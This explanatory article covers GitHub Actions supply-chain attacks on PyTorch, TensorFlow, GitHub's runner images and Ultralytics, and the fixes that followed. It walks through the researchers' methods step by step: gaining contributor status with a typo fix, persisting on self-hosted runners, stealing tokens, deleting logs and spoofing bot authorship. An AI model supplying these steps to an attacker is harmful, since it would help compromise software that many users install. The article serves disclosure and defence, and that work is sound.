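# Continuous-integration attacks on PyTorch and Ultralytics

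## How ML projects test and publish code automatically

Continuous integration (CI) is the automated building and testing of software whenever someone proposes or makes a change. Many projects also use their CI system to publish releases, so whoever controls that system can change what users install. In 2023 two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, took over build machines used by PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, and used them to obtain credentials that would have let them replace its releases. They reported the weakness to Meta, and the details became public in January 2024. In December 2024 an attacker got malicious releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, onto the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most people install Python software. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*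 (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) attributes the attack to compromised build workflows and a poisoned build cache.

Both projects keep their code on GitHub and use its CI service, GitHub Actions. A project configures GitHub Actions with workflows, which are files in the repository that define which commands run after which event, such as a new commit, a proposed change, a comment or a scheduled time. Each workflow consists of one or more jobs. Each job is a list of steps and runs on a machine called a runner.

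### One change on its way to PyPI

Suppose Ana, an outside developer, finds a bug in an image library. She can't write to the library's repository, so she makes her own copy (a fork), fixes the bug there and asks the maintainers to merge her fix. This request is called a fork pull request, and anyone with a GitHub account can open one.

Opening the pull request starts the library's test workflow. If that workflow uses the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, a runner fetches the project's code with Ana's change already merged into it and runs the tests. The runner therefore executes whatever Ana changed in the library, the test scripts or even the workflow file. Because her code could steal any credentials available to the job, GitHub limits what the job receives. Every job gets a GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential for acting on the repository, but the one in Ana's job is read-only. The job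 also gets no stored secrets, which are passwords and keys that maintainers save in the settings of a repository or an organisation for workflows to use.

A maintainer may also have to approve the run before it starts. In 2023, GitHub's default required this only for people who had never contributed to the project. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that a stranger can get past the check with a harmless first contribution such as a typo fix. In July 2026, GitHub also began holding back runs it finds suspicious in public repositories, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

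After the tests pass, a maintainer reads Ana's change and merges it into the default branch, the main line of the code. The merge counts as a push, so it starts the workflows that respond to pushes. These workflows still run what Ana wrote, but because someone with write access has accepted it, GitHub gives their jobs any stored secrets that the workflow refers to. Depending on the permissions the maintainers set, the jobs' GITHUB_TOKEN may also be able to change code, edit releases or start other workflows. In repositories created before February 2023, the token has write access unless somebody has changed the default. These runs often also save a cache of downloaded or compiled files, which later runs reuse to save time.

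Some weeks later, a maintainer starts the release workflow to publish a new version, for instance by attaching a version label to a commit. By default, everyone with write access can trigger workflows, although GitHub introduced rules in June 2026 that let a project restrict this (GitHub, 2026). A runner fetches the labelled code, may restore the cache, and builds the package files. During the build, it executes the project's own code, every build tool and dependency that the build downloads, and anything the cache contained. The runner then uploads the package files to PyPI.

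The workflow needs a credential that PyPI accepts to upload the package. Traditionally this is a PyPI API token, a password-like string that the maintainers create once and store as a secret. Anyone with a copy can publish under the project's name from any computer until someone revokes it. PyPI also offers trusted publishing, which replaces the stored token with a short-lived proof of the workflow's identity. With either method, anyone who downloads the newest version of the library after the upload gets whatever the runner built.

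Large projects also tend to store personal access tokens, which are GitHub credentials that belong to a user or bot account. Ana's change never needed one, but maintainers often use them when a workflow has to act on a second repository or do something else that the GITHUB_TOKEN does not allow. A GITHUB_TOKEN works for a single repository and expires with its job, whereas a personal access token can cover many repositories and still works after the job has ended, so it is much more useful to a thief.

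### Two triggers that look alike

Withholding everything from fork pull requests is safe but awkward. A workflow that does no more than stick a "documentation" label on Ana's pull request needs permission to write to the repository. For chores like this GitHub provides a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which also responds to a pull request but runs with the main repository's privileges. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* sets out how the two differ when the request comes from a fork:

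| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | From the proposed merge, so the outsider can edit it | From the main repository's default branch |
| Code that the runner fetches by default | The project's code with the outsider's change | The default branch, without the outsider's change |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | Can read and write, unless maintainers restrict it |
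| Stored secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets |

Used as GitHub intended, `pull_request_target` is reasonably safe. The job is powerful, but none of Ana's code runs in it. (Before 8 December 2025 the workflow file could come from any branch of the main repository that the pull request named as its destination. An old, vulnerable copy on a forgotten branch therefore stayed usable after the maintainers had repaired the default branch, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* explains.)

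A workflow becomes dangerous when its author overrides the default and tells the runner to fetch the fork's version instead. This is understandable when the author wants to test outside contributions and the tests need a password for a private package registry, which `pull_request` will not supply. Fetching the files is harmless by itself, but the next step usually builds or tests them, which runs Ana's build script with the project's token and secrets. Security people call this a "pwn request", after the hacker slang for taking something over. Fiedler and Larson argue that the affected maintainers were not careless, since the unsafe version is "one line away from the safe one".

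An outsider can also exploit a privileged workflow that doesn't fetch any of their files. Whoever opens a pull request chooses some of its text, such as the title or branch name. If the workflow pastes that text into a command, the runner may execute part of it. This is called template injection, and it is how the Ultralytics attack began. Like `pull_request_target`, the `issue_comment` trigger gives the job the repository's token and secrets, and it fires when anyone comments on an issue or pull request.

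GitHub tightened these rules in 2026, long after both attacks. Since 18 June, version 7 of the standard step for fetching code has blocked the usual ways of pulling a fork's code into a `pull_request_target` job (GitHub, 2026). GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for 16 July, but a workflow that names one exact version of the step keeps the old behaviour until someone updates it. Workflow authors can still turn the protection off, and it does not cover code fetched by other commands. On 26 June, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that jobs an outsider can trigger may read the default branch's cache but not write to it.

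The newest and most drastic rule, announced in GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), blocks the trigger in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. GitHub first planned the change for 2 November, then postponed it by a month and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each, on 9 and 16 November, so that maintainers could find out what would break.

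### Whose machine runs the job

These rules govern which code a job runs and which credentials it receives, but what the job leaves behind on the machine depends on who operates the runner.

Most projects use runners that GitHub hosts. GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each job and deletes it afterwards, so even if Ana's tests damage the machine or plant something on it, the next job starts on a clean one. A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project operates itself and is responsible for securing. It can be a physical computer, a virtual machine or a container, and it needs only GitHub's runner program and a connection to the repository.

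By default, any workflow in a repository can use a self-hosted runner attached to that repository, including a workflow that arrives with a fork pull request. A runner set up the ordinary way is also persistent, which means it takes one job after another without being wiped in between. If Ana's tests start a background program, that program can still be running when the next job begins, and any changes she made to files remain.

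This undoes most of the protection that `pull_request` offers. Ana's job had a read-only token and no secrets, but the next job may be triggered by a push and have a token with write access. While that job runs, its token is stored on the same disk as Ana's program, so the program only has to wait for it to appear. The PyTorch researchers got their first powerful credential this way.

An ephemeral runner closes the route because the operator destroys it after one job. The stranger's code can still do harm during that job, particularly if the machine can reach the project's internal network. So OWASP also recommends limiting the runner's network access, keeping sensitive data off it, and having a maintainer approve every run that an outsider triggers. Its general advice is not to attach self-hosted runners to public repositories.

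### Why ML projects run their own machines anyway

That advice is easy to follow for a small text-processing library but close to impossible for a deep-learning framework, mainly because of the hardware. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 ML projects and asked, among other things, what makes CI different in their field. Thirty-two answers mentioned the need for more computing resources. One participant explained that many models are too large to test on an ordinary processor, so the tests need a graphics processor (GPU), and that because most CI platforms do not offer one, users have to set up and manage their own runner.

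GPUs also come in many kinds, and a framework has to work on all those that its users own. In 2023, PyTorch's runners included some with AMD GPUs and some with ARM chips, as well as the more usual Intel ones. *Implement Test Infrastructure with Self-Hosted Runner*, a more recent Red Hat work ticket, covers testing PyTorch on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Red Hat's engineers split the test suite into three parts, and later into five. Hardware like this is expensive, and PyTorch asks outside organisations for cloud credits or money to maintain and expand its CI machines. A project that depends on donated computing time has a reason to keep a machine running between jobs instead of rebuilding it each time, though GPU runners can also be ephemeral.

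ML projects also tend to have longer builds than other software. In the survey, 63.2% of practitioners said this is often or always the case, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bernardo and colleagues of 93 ML projects with 92 others. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) covers 269,930 GitHub Actions builds from 107 projects. The longest 18% of these builds, which ran for about 39 minutes or more, took 80% of all build time. Frameworks and other infrastructure projects produced 98% of these long builds, while projects that only use an existing ML library had the shortest typical builds.

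Neither study measured security, but build length bears on it in two ways. A GITHUB_TOKEN stays valid while its job runs, so a long job gives an intruder on the same machine more time to use the token. Long builds also make caches attractive, since a cache spares the runner from downloading or compiling the same things again. (The gain may be smaller than people assume. Huang and colleagues found that whether a workflow used a cache had little to do with whether its builds were among the longest.)

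The same figures suggest that only some ML projects are exposed. Huang and colleagues started with 3,981 ML projects and kept the 2,705 that were active in 2025 and whose default branch had one of the two usual names. Only 454 of those had a recognisable test workflow on GitHub Actions. Many ML repositories do not have much of a build system to attack. The exposed projects are the frameworks and widely used packages, whose releases also end up on the most computers.

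In 2023, PyTorch had about 3,500 contributors and more than 70 workflows, and typically ran over ten of them an hour. Every past contributor could start test runs without anyone's approval. Approving each run by hand is manageable in a quiet repository, but at PyTorch's volume it would take up much of a maintainer's day, and approval by a tired maintainer is a weak safeguard. Having so many workflows also adds risk, because an attacker needs only one that combines a stranger's code with a useful credential, while the maintainers have to find them all.

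Both projects broke the rule that code from strangers must not share a machine, a cache or a credential with the release process. PyTorch ran pull requests from forks on persistent machines that also ran jobs with write access. At Ultralytics, a `pull_request_target` workflow that could write to the default branch's cache executed text supplied by an outsider. The release workflow later built the package with files from that cache.

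## How two researchers went from a typo fix to PyTorch's release credentials

Stawinski and Khan started with no more access to PyTorch than any other GitHub user. Both had worked at Praetorian, a security company, but they did this research on nights and weekends, independently of their employers. Khan recounted in *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview* (2024) that they signed a contract to share any bounties, the payments companies make for privately reported security flaws. By 9 August 2023, when they reported the weakness to Meta, they had obtained two GitHub tokens belonging to PyTorch's bots and a set of keys to its cloud storage.

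Almost all the details come from the two researchers, mainly from an account Stawinski published in January 2024. Meta later paid a bounty, which is good evidence that the attack was real but does not confirm everything they believed they could have done next.

### A method first tried on GitHub

Khan worked out the approach in July 2023 on GitHub's own repository for building the system images of its hosted runners. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes how GitHub had attached persistent self-hosted runners to this public repository, against the advice in its own documentation. Khan opened a new account on 17 July and submitted a one-character correction on 18 July, which was merged on 20 July. A day later, Khan used a second pull request to put code on GitHub's machines. Khan kept control of one of them for five days, and GitHub paid $20,000 for the report.

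Khan then asked Stawinski to help look for other repositories with the same problem, and PyTorch was one of the first they tried. In *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, their slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, they break the problem into three lapses: the default approval setting, a persistent self-hosted runner on a public repository, and tokens or secrets that are more powerful than the job needs. Many teams have one of these lapses, but PyTorch had all three. Together they let a stranger use a pull request to get the project's credentials, although no program involved has a bug that anyone could patch.

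### What the public logs gave away

The researchers could check most of this before changing anything, because anyone can read a public repository's workflow files and download its run logs. An attacker can therefore plan the whole operation without doing anything a maintainer might notice.

They began with Gato, a Praetorian tool that searches workflow files and logs for self-hosted runners. It found several at PyTorch, with names such as "worker-rocm-amd-30", and reported that they were persistent, meaning that nobody wiped the machines between jobs. Outsiders can usually tell this from the logs, because the standard step for fetching code records that it is removing the previous job's files. Khan notes that a recurring runner name is another clue, because ephemeral runners typically get random names.

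Stawinski and Khan could not look up PyTorch's approval setting directly, so they went through old pull requests. They found several in which a previous contributor's change had started test runs that nobody had approved, which meant PyTorch was probably using GitHub's default.

Finally, the researchers checked whether PyTorch had credentials worth stealing. Workflow files have to refer to secrets by name, though they don't contain the secrets themselves. In PyTorch's files, the researchers found references to a pair of keys for uploading to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider where the project stored files. They also found references to personal access tokens for two bots and a token for conda, another system for distributing Python software.

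### Becoming a contributor

Stawinski and Khan had to get past the approval rule for newcomers, which GitHub (2021) had introduced in April 2021. They found a typo in one of PyTorch's documentation files and submitted a correction, which a maintainer merged. After that, their pull requests could start test runs without approval.

A careful maintainer would have approved the typo fix. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to read the proposed changes before approving a run, and to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds the workflow files. A corrected typo passes that inspection because it is harmless. The default setting requires an inspection of only the first pull request, so an attacker can send a harmless one first and the malicious one second. The Black Hat slides summarize the problem as "Becoming a Contributor is Not a Security Boundary".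 Khan also insisted that, in the attack on GitHub, the employees who accepted the one-character fix had done nothing wrong.

PyTorch could have chosen a stricter setting that requires approval for every outside collaborator, regardless of past contributions. Commenting on Stawinski's account in *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked GitHub for a button that approves a single run, separate from one that also lets the person start future runs. Maintainers would then at least know what they were granting. The change would have done little about the thousands of people who had already contributed to PyTorch, any of whom could have done what the researchers did next.

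### Staying on the machine

The second pull request contained the attack. The researchers submitted it as a draft, so the maintainers received no notification, and they gave the run a title that sounded like routine cleanup.

It consisted mainly of a rewritten workflow file. An outsider can edit even the line that sets which kind of runner executes the job. Khan had done this at GitHub to move a formatting check from a hosted runner to the self-hosted ones. A project can therefore be vulnerable even if its own test workflows for outside contributions use hosted runners, because a fork pull request can switch a job to a self-hosted runner unless the project has restricted which workflows may use it.

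The rewritten PyTorch workflow was set to run on three self-hosted machines: one running Linux on an ARM chip, one running Linux on an Intel chip, and one running Windows. On each, it downloaded and ran a script meant to keep the researchers connected after the job ended.

Intruders normally do this by installing a remote-control program, but security software may recognise the program and a firewall may block its traffic. Stawinski and Khan instead installed a second copy of GitHub's own runner program and registered it with a private GitHub organisation they controlled, a technique they call "runner on runner". A PyTorch build machine already ran that program and had to be able to reach GitHub's servers, so a second copy was unlikely to trigger security tools. The researchers then ran commands on the machine by starting workflows in their private repository.

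When a job ends, the runner program normally shuts down any processes the job has left behind. The script Khan used at GitHub exempted the second runner from this clean-up, and the runner then survived because nobody wiped the machine. On one of GitHub's machines, however, Khan had accidentally installed the second runner inside the folder of downloaded code, and the next scheduled build deleted the runner while tidying that folder. This tidying gives the next job a fresh copy of the code but leaves the rest of the disk alone, so it does not make the machine secure.

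The researchers tested their connection on a machine called "jenkins-worker-rocm-amd-34" and found that they had full administrator rights on it. (Stawinski's account does not explain how this AMD machine relates to the three that the workflow asked for, and presents the workflow only as roughly what they used.)

Stawinski and Khan now controlled part of PyTorch's hardware, but their fork pull request had given them no useful credential. Marcus Young had got about this far on a single PyTorch runner earlier in 2023. Stawinski and Khan had seen companies respond vaguely to such reports because it was unclear what an attacker could do with that access, so they kept going until they found out.

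### Waiting for a more powerful token

The researchers then mostly waited. They could see from the logs that one of PyTorch's own workflows, `periodic.yml`, had run on the AMD machine with extensive write permissions.

Such a job usually begins by downloading the project's code, and the standard step for this uses the job's token to authenticate with GitHub. In 2023 the step also saved the token in the downloaded copy's configuration file so that later commands in the job could use it. The researchers had administrator rights and could read any file on the machine, so they waited for a job that did not come from a pull request and copied its token.

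The token had write access, which downloading public code does not require, possibly because a later step in the same job needed it. A project can set a token's permissions for a whole workflow or for one job, but not for an individual step, according to *Granite* (2025), a study of GitHub Actions permissions. Another possible reason is that PyTorch's repository is old enough to have begun with GitHub's former default, which gave every token write access. Stawinski does not say which reason applied at PyTorch.

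A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN works only until it expires, which can take longer on a self-hosted runner. According to GitHub's documentation, a job can last up to six hours on a GitHub-hosted runner and five days on a self-hosted one, where GitHub will keep renewing the token for up to 24 hours. Stawinski and Khan had also developed ways to prolong a job from inside the machine. They were not worried about running out of time at PyTorch, because so many jobs ran there each day that they could always take another token.

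In version 6 of the download step, GitHub moved the token from the repository's configuration file to the runner's temporary folder, according to *ci* (Schindelin, 2026), a note on the build files of the Git project. This protects against accidents, such as a later step packaging the whole code folder with the token inside. It would probably not have stopped Stawinski and Khan, who could also read the temporary folder. At GitHub, Khan had planned to collect other secrets from that folder.

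The researchers first used the stolen token to delete the logs of their own pull request's runs. The token also let them edit PyTorch's GitHub releases, which are pages that present each version of the software along with files for download. They then added Stawinski's name to the title of the page for PyTorch 2.0.1, the latest version at the time. With the same access, they could have attached a malicious file described as a ready-built copy of PyTorch, with a note telling people to run it, but they did not.

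Most people do not install PyTorch from the release page, so a fake file there would reach only those who downloaded and trusted it. The researchers did not report obtaining a token for PyPI. To reach people who install PyTorch in the usual way, an attacker would have needed better credentials to get malicious code into the project itself or into the process that builds its packages.

### Taking secrets from a machine they did not control

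Of the credentials named in the workflow files, the researchers were most interested in the two bots' longer-lived personal access tokens. A workflow called `weekly.yml` used both.

That workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted runner, so the tokens would never appear on any machine that Stawinski and Khan controlled, including the AMD one. They needed to make the hosted runner execute their code, and PyTorch gave them a chance to test whether this was possible.

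The stolen GITHUB_TOKEN had permission to start workflows. GitHub normally ignores events caused by a GITHUB_TOKEN, because a workflow whose own changes triggered new runs could loop forever. In September 2022, GitHub made an exception for workflows that someone starts explicitly, reasoning that a deliberate request is unlikely to create an accidental loop. The exception also allowed anyone who stole a token with the right permissions to start any workflow that accepted manual starts, including `weekly.yml`.

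The researchers had to change what the workflow did as well as start it, but GitHub does not let a GITHUB_TOKEN modify workflow files. `weekly.yml` ran a second workflow, which ran a script stored elsewhere in the repository. GitHub's restriction did not cover that script, so the researchers could edit it to control what the job executed without changing either workflow file.

They could also run the altered script without getting it past a reviewer, because someone who starts a workflow manually can choose which branch it runs from, and the runner uses that branch's files. The researchers took another GITHUB_TOKEN from a running job, used it to create a branch in PyTorch's repository, and put their version of the script there, leaving the main branch unchanged. Then they ran `weekly.yml` from the new branch.

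GitHub gave the job both bot tokens because it treated the workflow as PyTorch's own, running on a branch of the main repository. A pull request from a fork would have received neither token. Creating a branch in the main repository requires write access, which normally belongs to people the project trusts, but the stolen token had it too.

The altered script encrypted the two tokens and printed the result in the run's logs. The logs were public, but only the researchers had the key to decrypt the tokens. They copied the encrypted text, cancelled the run and deleted the logs.

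The hosted runner worked as intended and started clean, with no trace of the earlier intrusion. This did not protect the secrets, because the researchers could tell GitHub what to run on that machine and didn't need to break into it. Replacing the persistent runners would have closed the route they used to get their first token, but anyone who got a similar token another way could still have taken the remaining steps.

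The execution rules that GitHub introduced in June 2026 can now obstruct this step by reserving manual starts for maintainers.

### What the credentials could reach

The researchers used Gato again to check what the two tokens could access. The tokens belonged to accounts called pytorchbot and pytorchupdatebot, and together they gave access to more than 93 repositories in PyTorch's GitHub organisation, whereas the researchers' earlier tokens had worked on only one. Many of these repositories were private, and the tokens gave administrative control over several.

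To show that the first theft had not been a fluke, they repeated the procedure and took the AWS keys of the pytorchbot user. They used these keys to list the contents of a storage bucket (a cloud folder) named "pytorch", found production releases of PyTorch in it, and confirmed that they could write to it. They could have taken other keys and tokens, but decided that they had shown enough and should report the problem quickly.

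Accounts of the attack often mix up what the researchers did with what they could have done, so the table keeps the two apart.

| Target | What they did | What they judged possible | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub release page | Added Stawinski's name to the title of release 2.0.1 | Attaching a malicious file presented as PyTorch | Whether they could also have overwritten the release's source files |
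| Bot tokens | Read both tokens and listed the repositories they covered | Hiding malicious code in a less closely watched PyTorch repository | Whether a maintainer would have noticed |
| Main branch of PyTorch | Studied how earlier pull requests had been merged | Using the bots to propose, approve and merge their own code | Whether the merge would have succeeded |
| AWS bucket | Read the keys, listed the files and confirmed write access | Replacing stored releases with altered ones | Who downloads from the bucket |

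The most serious possibility was a change to the main branch, since code merged there goes into later versions of PyTorch. PyTorch protected the branch, so a stolen token was not enough to overwrite it, and changes needed approval. But the researchers had access to two bot accounts, so they could propose a change with one, approve it with the other, and then have a third bot, pytorchmergebot, merge it. The approval rule assumes that two accounts represent two people, or at least two independent decisions, but here one attacker would have controlled both.

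The researchers never tried the merge. Older pull requests suggested to them that the bots had the necessary permissions, and they may well have been correct, but a check that was not visible from outside could still have stopped it. Testing it would have meant putting unwanted code into the main branch of widely used software, so it is understandable that they left the question open. The abstract of their 2024 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, which Praetorian published, states without qualification that they could contribute code directly to the main branch. Stawinski's original account supports only the weaker claim that they probably could.

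The claims about the AWS bucket have grown in a similar way. Stawinski wrote that the two were still unsure which download sources used the files stored there. In a later summary, *PyTorch supply chain compromise*, StepSecurity said the researchers had verified that tampering with the files could compromise people who install PyTorch from its website. StepSecurity sells protection for GitHub Actions, and gives no evidence for the claim beyond the researchers' own work. It may be true, since the bucket contained production releases that people presumably downloaded, but the researchers did not show it. StepSecurity also says that the bot tokens gave administrative access to all of the roughly 93 repositories, while Stawinski claimed this for only several.

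The attack was serious despite these doubts. The researchers held credentials that could write to a store of PyTorch releases, and they had changed a release page that only the project's maintainers should have been able to edit. It remains uncertain how many users a malicious version would have reached, and how quickly.

### Why PyTorch was unlikely to notice

Stawinski and Khan wanted a full day to explore without interruption, so they first deleted the logs of the draft pull request, as Khan had done at GitHub. A suspicious maintainer would have started with those logs, which showed an unfamiliar workflow running a downloaded script on three of the project's machines. The permissions that let a job manage workflow runs also let an attacker remove the evidence of earlier runs.

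For the later steps, the researchers set the author name on their commit to pytorchmergebot, a PyTorch bot that was constantly active in the repository, so that the branch and the workflow run would appear to be the bot's work. They did not need access to the bot's account, because Git does not check author names.

The researchers thought PyTorch would have missed them even without these precautions. Its workflows ran so often that, according to Stawinski, the project reached GitHub's limit on runs for a single repository within a few days. One odd run would soon have been hard to spot among hundreds of ordinary ones. The weekly workflow was also a real PyTorch workflow, so an extra run would have looked strange only to someone who knew when it was due.

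The deletions left a gap, and Stawinski invited readers to find the pull request and see that its logs were missing. The new title on the release page was also visible to everyone. But the gap is much easier to find for someone who already knows about the attack. A maintainer who came across a closed draft without logs might have assumed that GitHub had discarded them.

Checking what a stolen token can reach may leave even less of a trace. Khan and Stawinski reported that when they later looked at two of Intel's GitHub organisations, mapping a personal access token's access produced no entries in the audit log. They used the same kind of check on PyTorch's bot tokens, but it is unknown whether PyTorch's organisation kept any record of it.

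All of this is the intruders' own assessment of how well they hid, and they had an interest in telling a good story. But the GitHub case also suggests that they were hard to detect. GitHub knew its own product better than any customer did, yet according to Khan it failed to detect the second runner on its machines. GitHub began making changes only after Khan sent in the report.

### Four months of correspondence with Meta

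SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation. The researchers still reported the problem through Meta's bounty programme, on 9 August 2023. A day later, Meta replied that it had passed the report to the appropriate product team.

Then they heard nothing for a month. They asked for news on 8 September, and four days later Meta said that it had none. On 16 October, 68 days after the report, Meta wrote that it considered the issue mitigated and asked them to say so if they disagreed. They replied the same day that the problem had not been fully fixed. Their main objection was that PyTorch had not adopted the stricter approval setting. It had decided to add several other controls and let previous contributors keep starting test runs without approval.

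The researchers wrote again on 1 November. Meta answered on 21 November that it had contacted a member of the team for an update. After two more weeks without an update, the researchers sent what Stawinski calls a strongly worded message about the delay and Meta's handling of the report. Meta replied the same day, 7 December, that it still believed the issue was mitigated and that the bounty was the only cause of the delay.

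On 15 December Meta awarded them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late. It also described its repairs in more detail and offered a call to discuss them. The $5,500 was a small part of the bounties from the wider campaign, which Praetorian puts at more than $250,000. It was also less than the $10,000 Young had received for getting onto one PyTorch runner without going any further. Stawinski doesn't explain how Meta decided the size of the award.

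The researchers declined the call on 16 December and asked one more question about the payment. By then, Stawinski wrote, they were pretty much done with PyTorch. In his account, which came out on 11 January 2024 (Wiz, *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration*, 2024), Stawinski called the fixes questionable but admitted that the two had not examined PyTorch's new setup closely enough to judge it.

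## How far the runner weakness spread and how PyTorch repaired it

Marcus Young had already warned PyTorch earlier in 2023, when he reported getting onto one of its runners. Stawinski later argued that PyTorch should have locked down its runners then. His argument is hard to dispute, since a stranger with one merged typo fix could still get onto several of them that summer.

Other organisations had made the same mistake. Praetorian counts dozens of reports in Khan and Stawinski's campaign, though Khan notes that confidentiality agreements cover most of them. In the GitHub and TensorFlow cases, which the two could describe publicly, the possible damage depended largely on which other jobs used the same machine.

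### The images behind GitHub's hosted runners

The repository that Khan entered with a typo fix in July 2023 produces the system images for GitHub's hosted runners. Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's build service, also uses these images. According to Khan, the repository was vulnerable to this attack from February until 25 July 2023.

Khan waited for a scheduled build and obtained a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access. The build scripts also contained administrator credentials for vCenter, the software that managed a private cloud of Mac machines at GitHub. Khan confirmed that the runner could reach vCenter's web page but did not log in. Other credentials gave access to an Azure storage account where build jobs saved their images.

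Khan never altered an image, but it appeared that an attacker could merge code into the main branch in a few steps. The stolen GITHUB_TOKEN could start a workflow that approved a pull request with a GitHub employee's personal access token and then merged it. An attacker could have changed, for example, the address from which the build downloads a tool. Khan thought such a change would very likely have gone unnoticed because the code changed quickly and GitHub released new images every week.

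Khan acknowledges that only GitHub knows whether changes to the main branch had to pass another check before reaching the production images. Without one, the attack would have reached even projects that followed the usual advice to use only hosted runners. Khan reported the weakness on 22 July. GitHub began repairs three days later and paid the bounty in November.

### TensorFlow's release token on a shared machine

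Khan and Stawinski reported a similar weakness in TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, on 1 August 2023. They did not exploit it, because they did not want to disrupt Google's systems. Praetorian published their account, *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, in January 2024. It relies on public workflow files and run logs.

TensorFlow had a few self-hosted runners, including one that tested the software on ARM chips. The name "runner6" appeared repeatedly in the logs, so that machine evidently persisted between jobs. Pull requests from past contributors started ARM tests without approval. An attacker could therefore have gained persistent access to the machine in the same way as at PyTorch.

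One of the test workflows that used the machine had a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access. An intruder could have used it to add files to TensorFlow's release pages or push code to unprotected branches. More seriously, the workflow that published TensorFlow's ARM packages also ran on a self-hosted runner and uploaded them with a stored PyPI token. An intruder could have waited for a release, read the token from the machine's memory and published a malicious package under TensorFlow's name. The researchers reported no equally direct route to users at PyTorch.

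They also saw a way to get a credential that was never on a self-hosted machine. A workflow for copying commits into release branches used a personal access token belonging to TensorFlow's Jenkins account (Jenkins is another build system). The person starting the workflow typed in the commit to copy, and the workflow pasted that text into a command. An attacker with the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN could have started the workflow and entered code instead of a commit name. This technique, called template injection, would have served the same purpose as the altered script at PyTorch.

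Google accepted the report on 14 August, although nobody had demonstrated the attack. That month it began requiring approval for every workflow run triggered by a pull request from a fork, even if the author had contributed before. TensorFlow also made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only in workflows that run on self-hosted runners. A read-only token cannot edit a release page or start the workflow that held the Jenkins token. The PyPI token was a separate credential, and Praetorian mentions no change to the job that used it, so the token's safety seems to have depended mainly on the new approval rule.

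### Why PyTorch did not simply require approval

Khan and Stawinski wanted PyTorch to adopt the approval setting that Google had chosen. Enabling it takes one change in a repository's settings, and it stops the attack before any hostile code runs. Khan calls it a "no-brainer" for public repositories with self-hosted runners. An attacker could still trick a maintainer into approving a run, but would have to hide the malicious part inside a larger, plausible change. Khan and Stawinski did little to disguise their PyTorch pull request, and a maintainer who read it would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

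Requiring maintainers to approve test runs would add to their work and delay tests for most of PyTorch's thousands of past contributors. Approval also does not limit what a hostile job can reach once someone has let it run, and it does not apply to an attacker who has taken over an account with write access. Restricting credentials and separating machines helps in both situations, which is a good argument for PyTorch's layered controls. It is a weaker argument for leaving approval out, because a project can use both.

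Another fix would have been to wipe every test machine after each job, but PyTorch had moved away from that practice before the attack. In *Set linux gpu instances to be non-ephemeral*, Eli Uriegas explained that the project was running into capacity limits and that persistent GPU machines would preserve capacity "at the expense of 'unclean' nodes". A later change by Uriegas, *Make linux.\*xlarge non-ephemeral*, did the same for other Linux runners. PyTorch was requesting so many new machines from AWS and GitHub that the services' rate limits threatened to delay its jobs.

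Most of PyTorch's self-hosted runners were on AWS, but the project's notes on its workflows list the AMD machines as an exception. Stawinski and Khan took their first powerful token from an AMD machine. PyTorch presumably could not replace that machine as easily as a rented one.

PyTorch later published CI rules that are closer to the researchers' position than the dispute suggests. PyTorch's *Security Policy* requires approval before workflows run on pull requests from "non-member contributors". Taken literally, this means that having a typo fix merged no longer lets someone run code on a test machine without approval. PyTorch had earlier declined to require this, so either the project tightened the setting afterwards or it counts some past contributors as members. PyTorch says the rule is meant to prevent misuse of its expensive hardware, and does not mention stolen credentials in that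 explanation.

To keep the number of approvals down, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access. But anyone with write access can create a branch in the main repository, which Stawinski and Khan could do only with a stolen token. The other rules therefore have to stop attacks from a large group of insiders and from anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

### Matching the rules to the 2023 attack

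PyTorch added the rules to its policy in a change titled *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. Its stated purpose was to explain when persistent runners are acceptable, why release builds should not use shared caches, and why nobody should treat temporary CI files as safe. The copy of the policy distributed with PyTorch 2.6 has the same wording. The rules do not mention Stawinski and Khan, and some may describe practices older than the attack. They also show only what PyTorch intends, which is weaker evidence than an independent test of the system.

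PyTorch builds and uploads its packages only on ephemeral runners, where an intruder cannot persist from one job to the next. This rule does not cover the periodic test workflow from which the researchers took their token in 2023. It would have stopped them from waiting for a release build and altering the package during it, a worse attack that they did not try.

Release builds also start from scratch, without compiled files saved by other builds. Otherwise, an intruder on a test machine could plant altered files in the shared cache for a clean release machine to fetch, bypassing the protection of ephemeral runners. This rule would not have interrupted the 2023 attack, which did not use a cache, and it makes release builds much slower. Because ordinary test builds could contain altered files, PyTorch warns against publishing files from them or running those files where they could reach sensitive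 information.

Upload jobs now run in what GitHub calls a deployment environment, which gives a job credentials only if the job meets certain conditions. PyTorch requires the job to run from a protected branch. This would have blocked the theft of the AWS keys, because the researchers obtained them by making a workflow run their code from a branch they had created.

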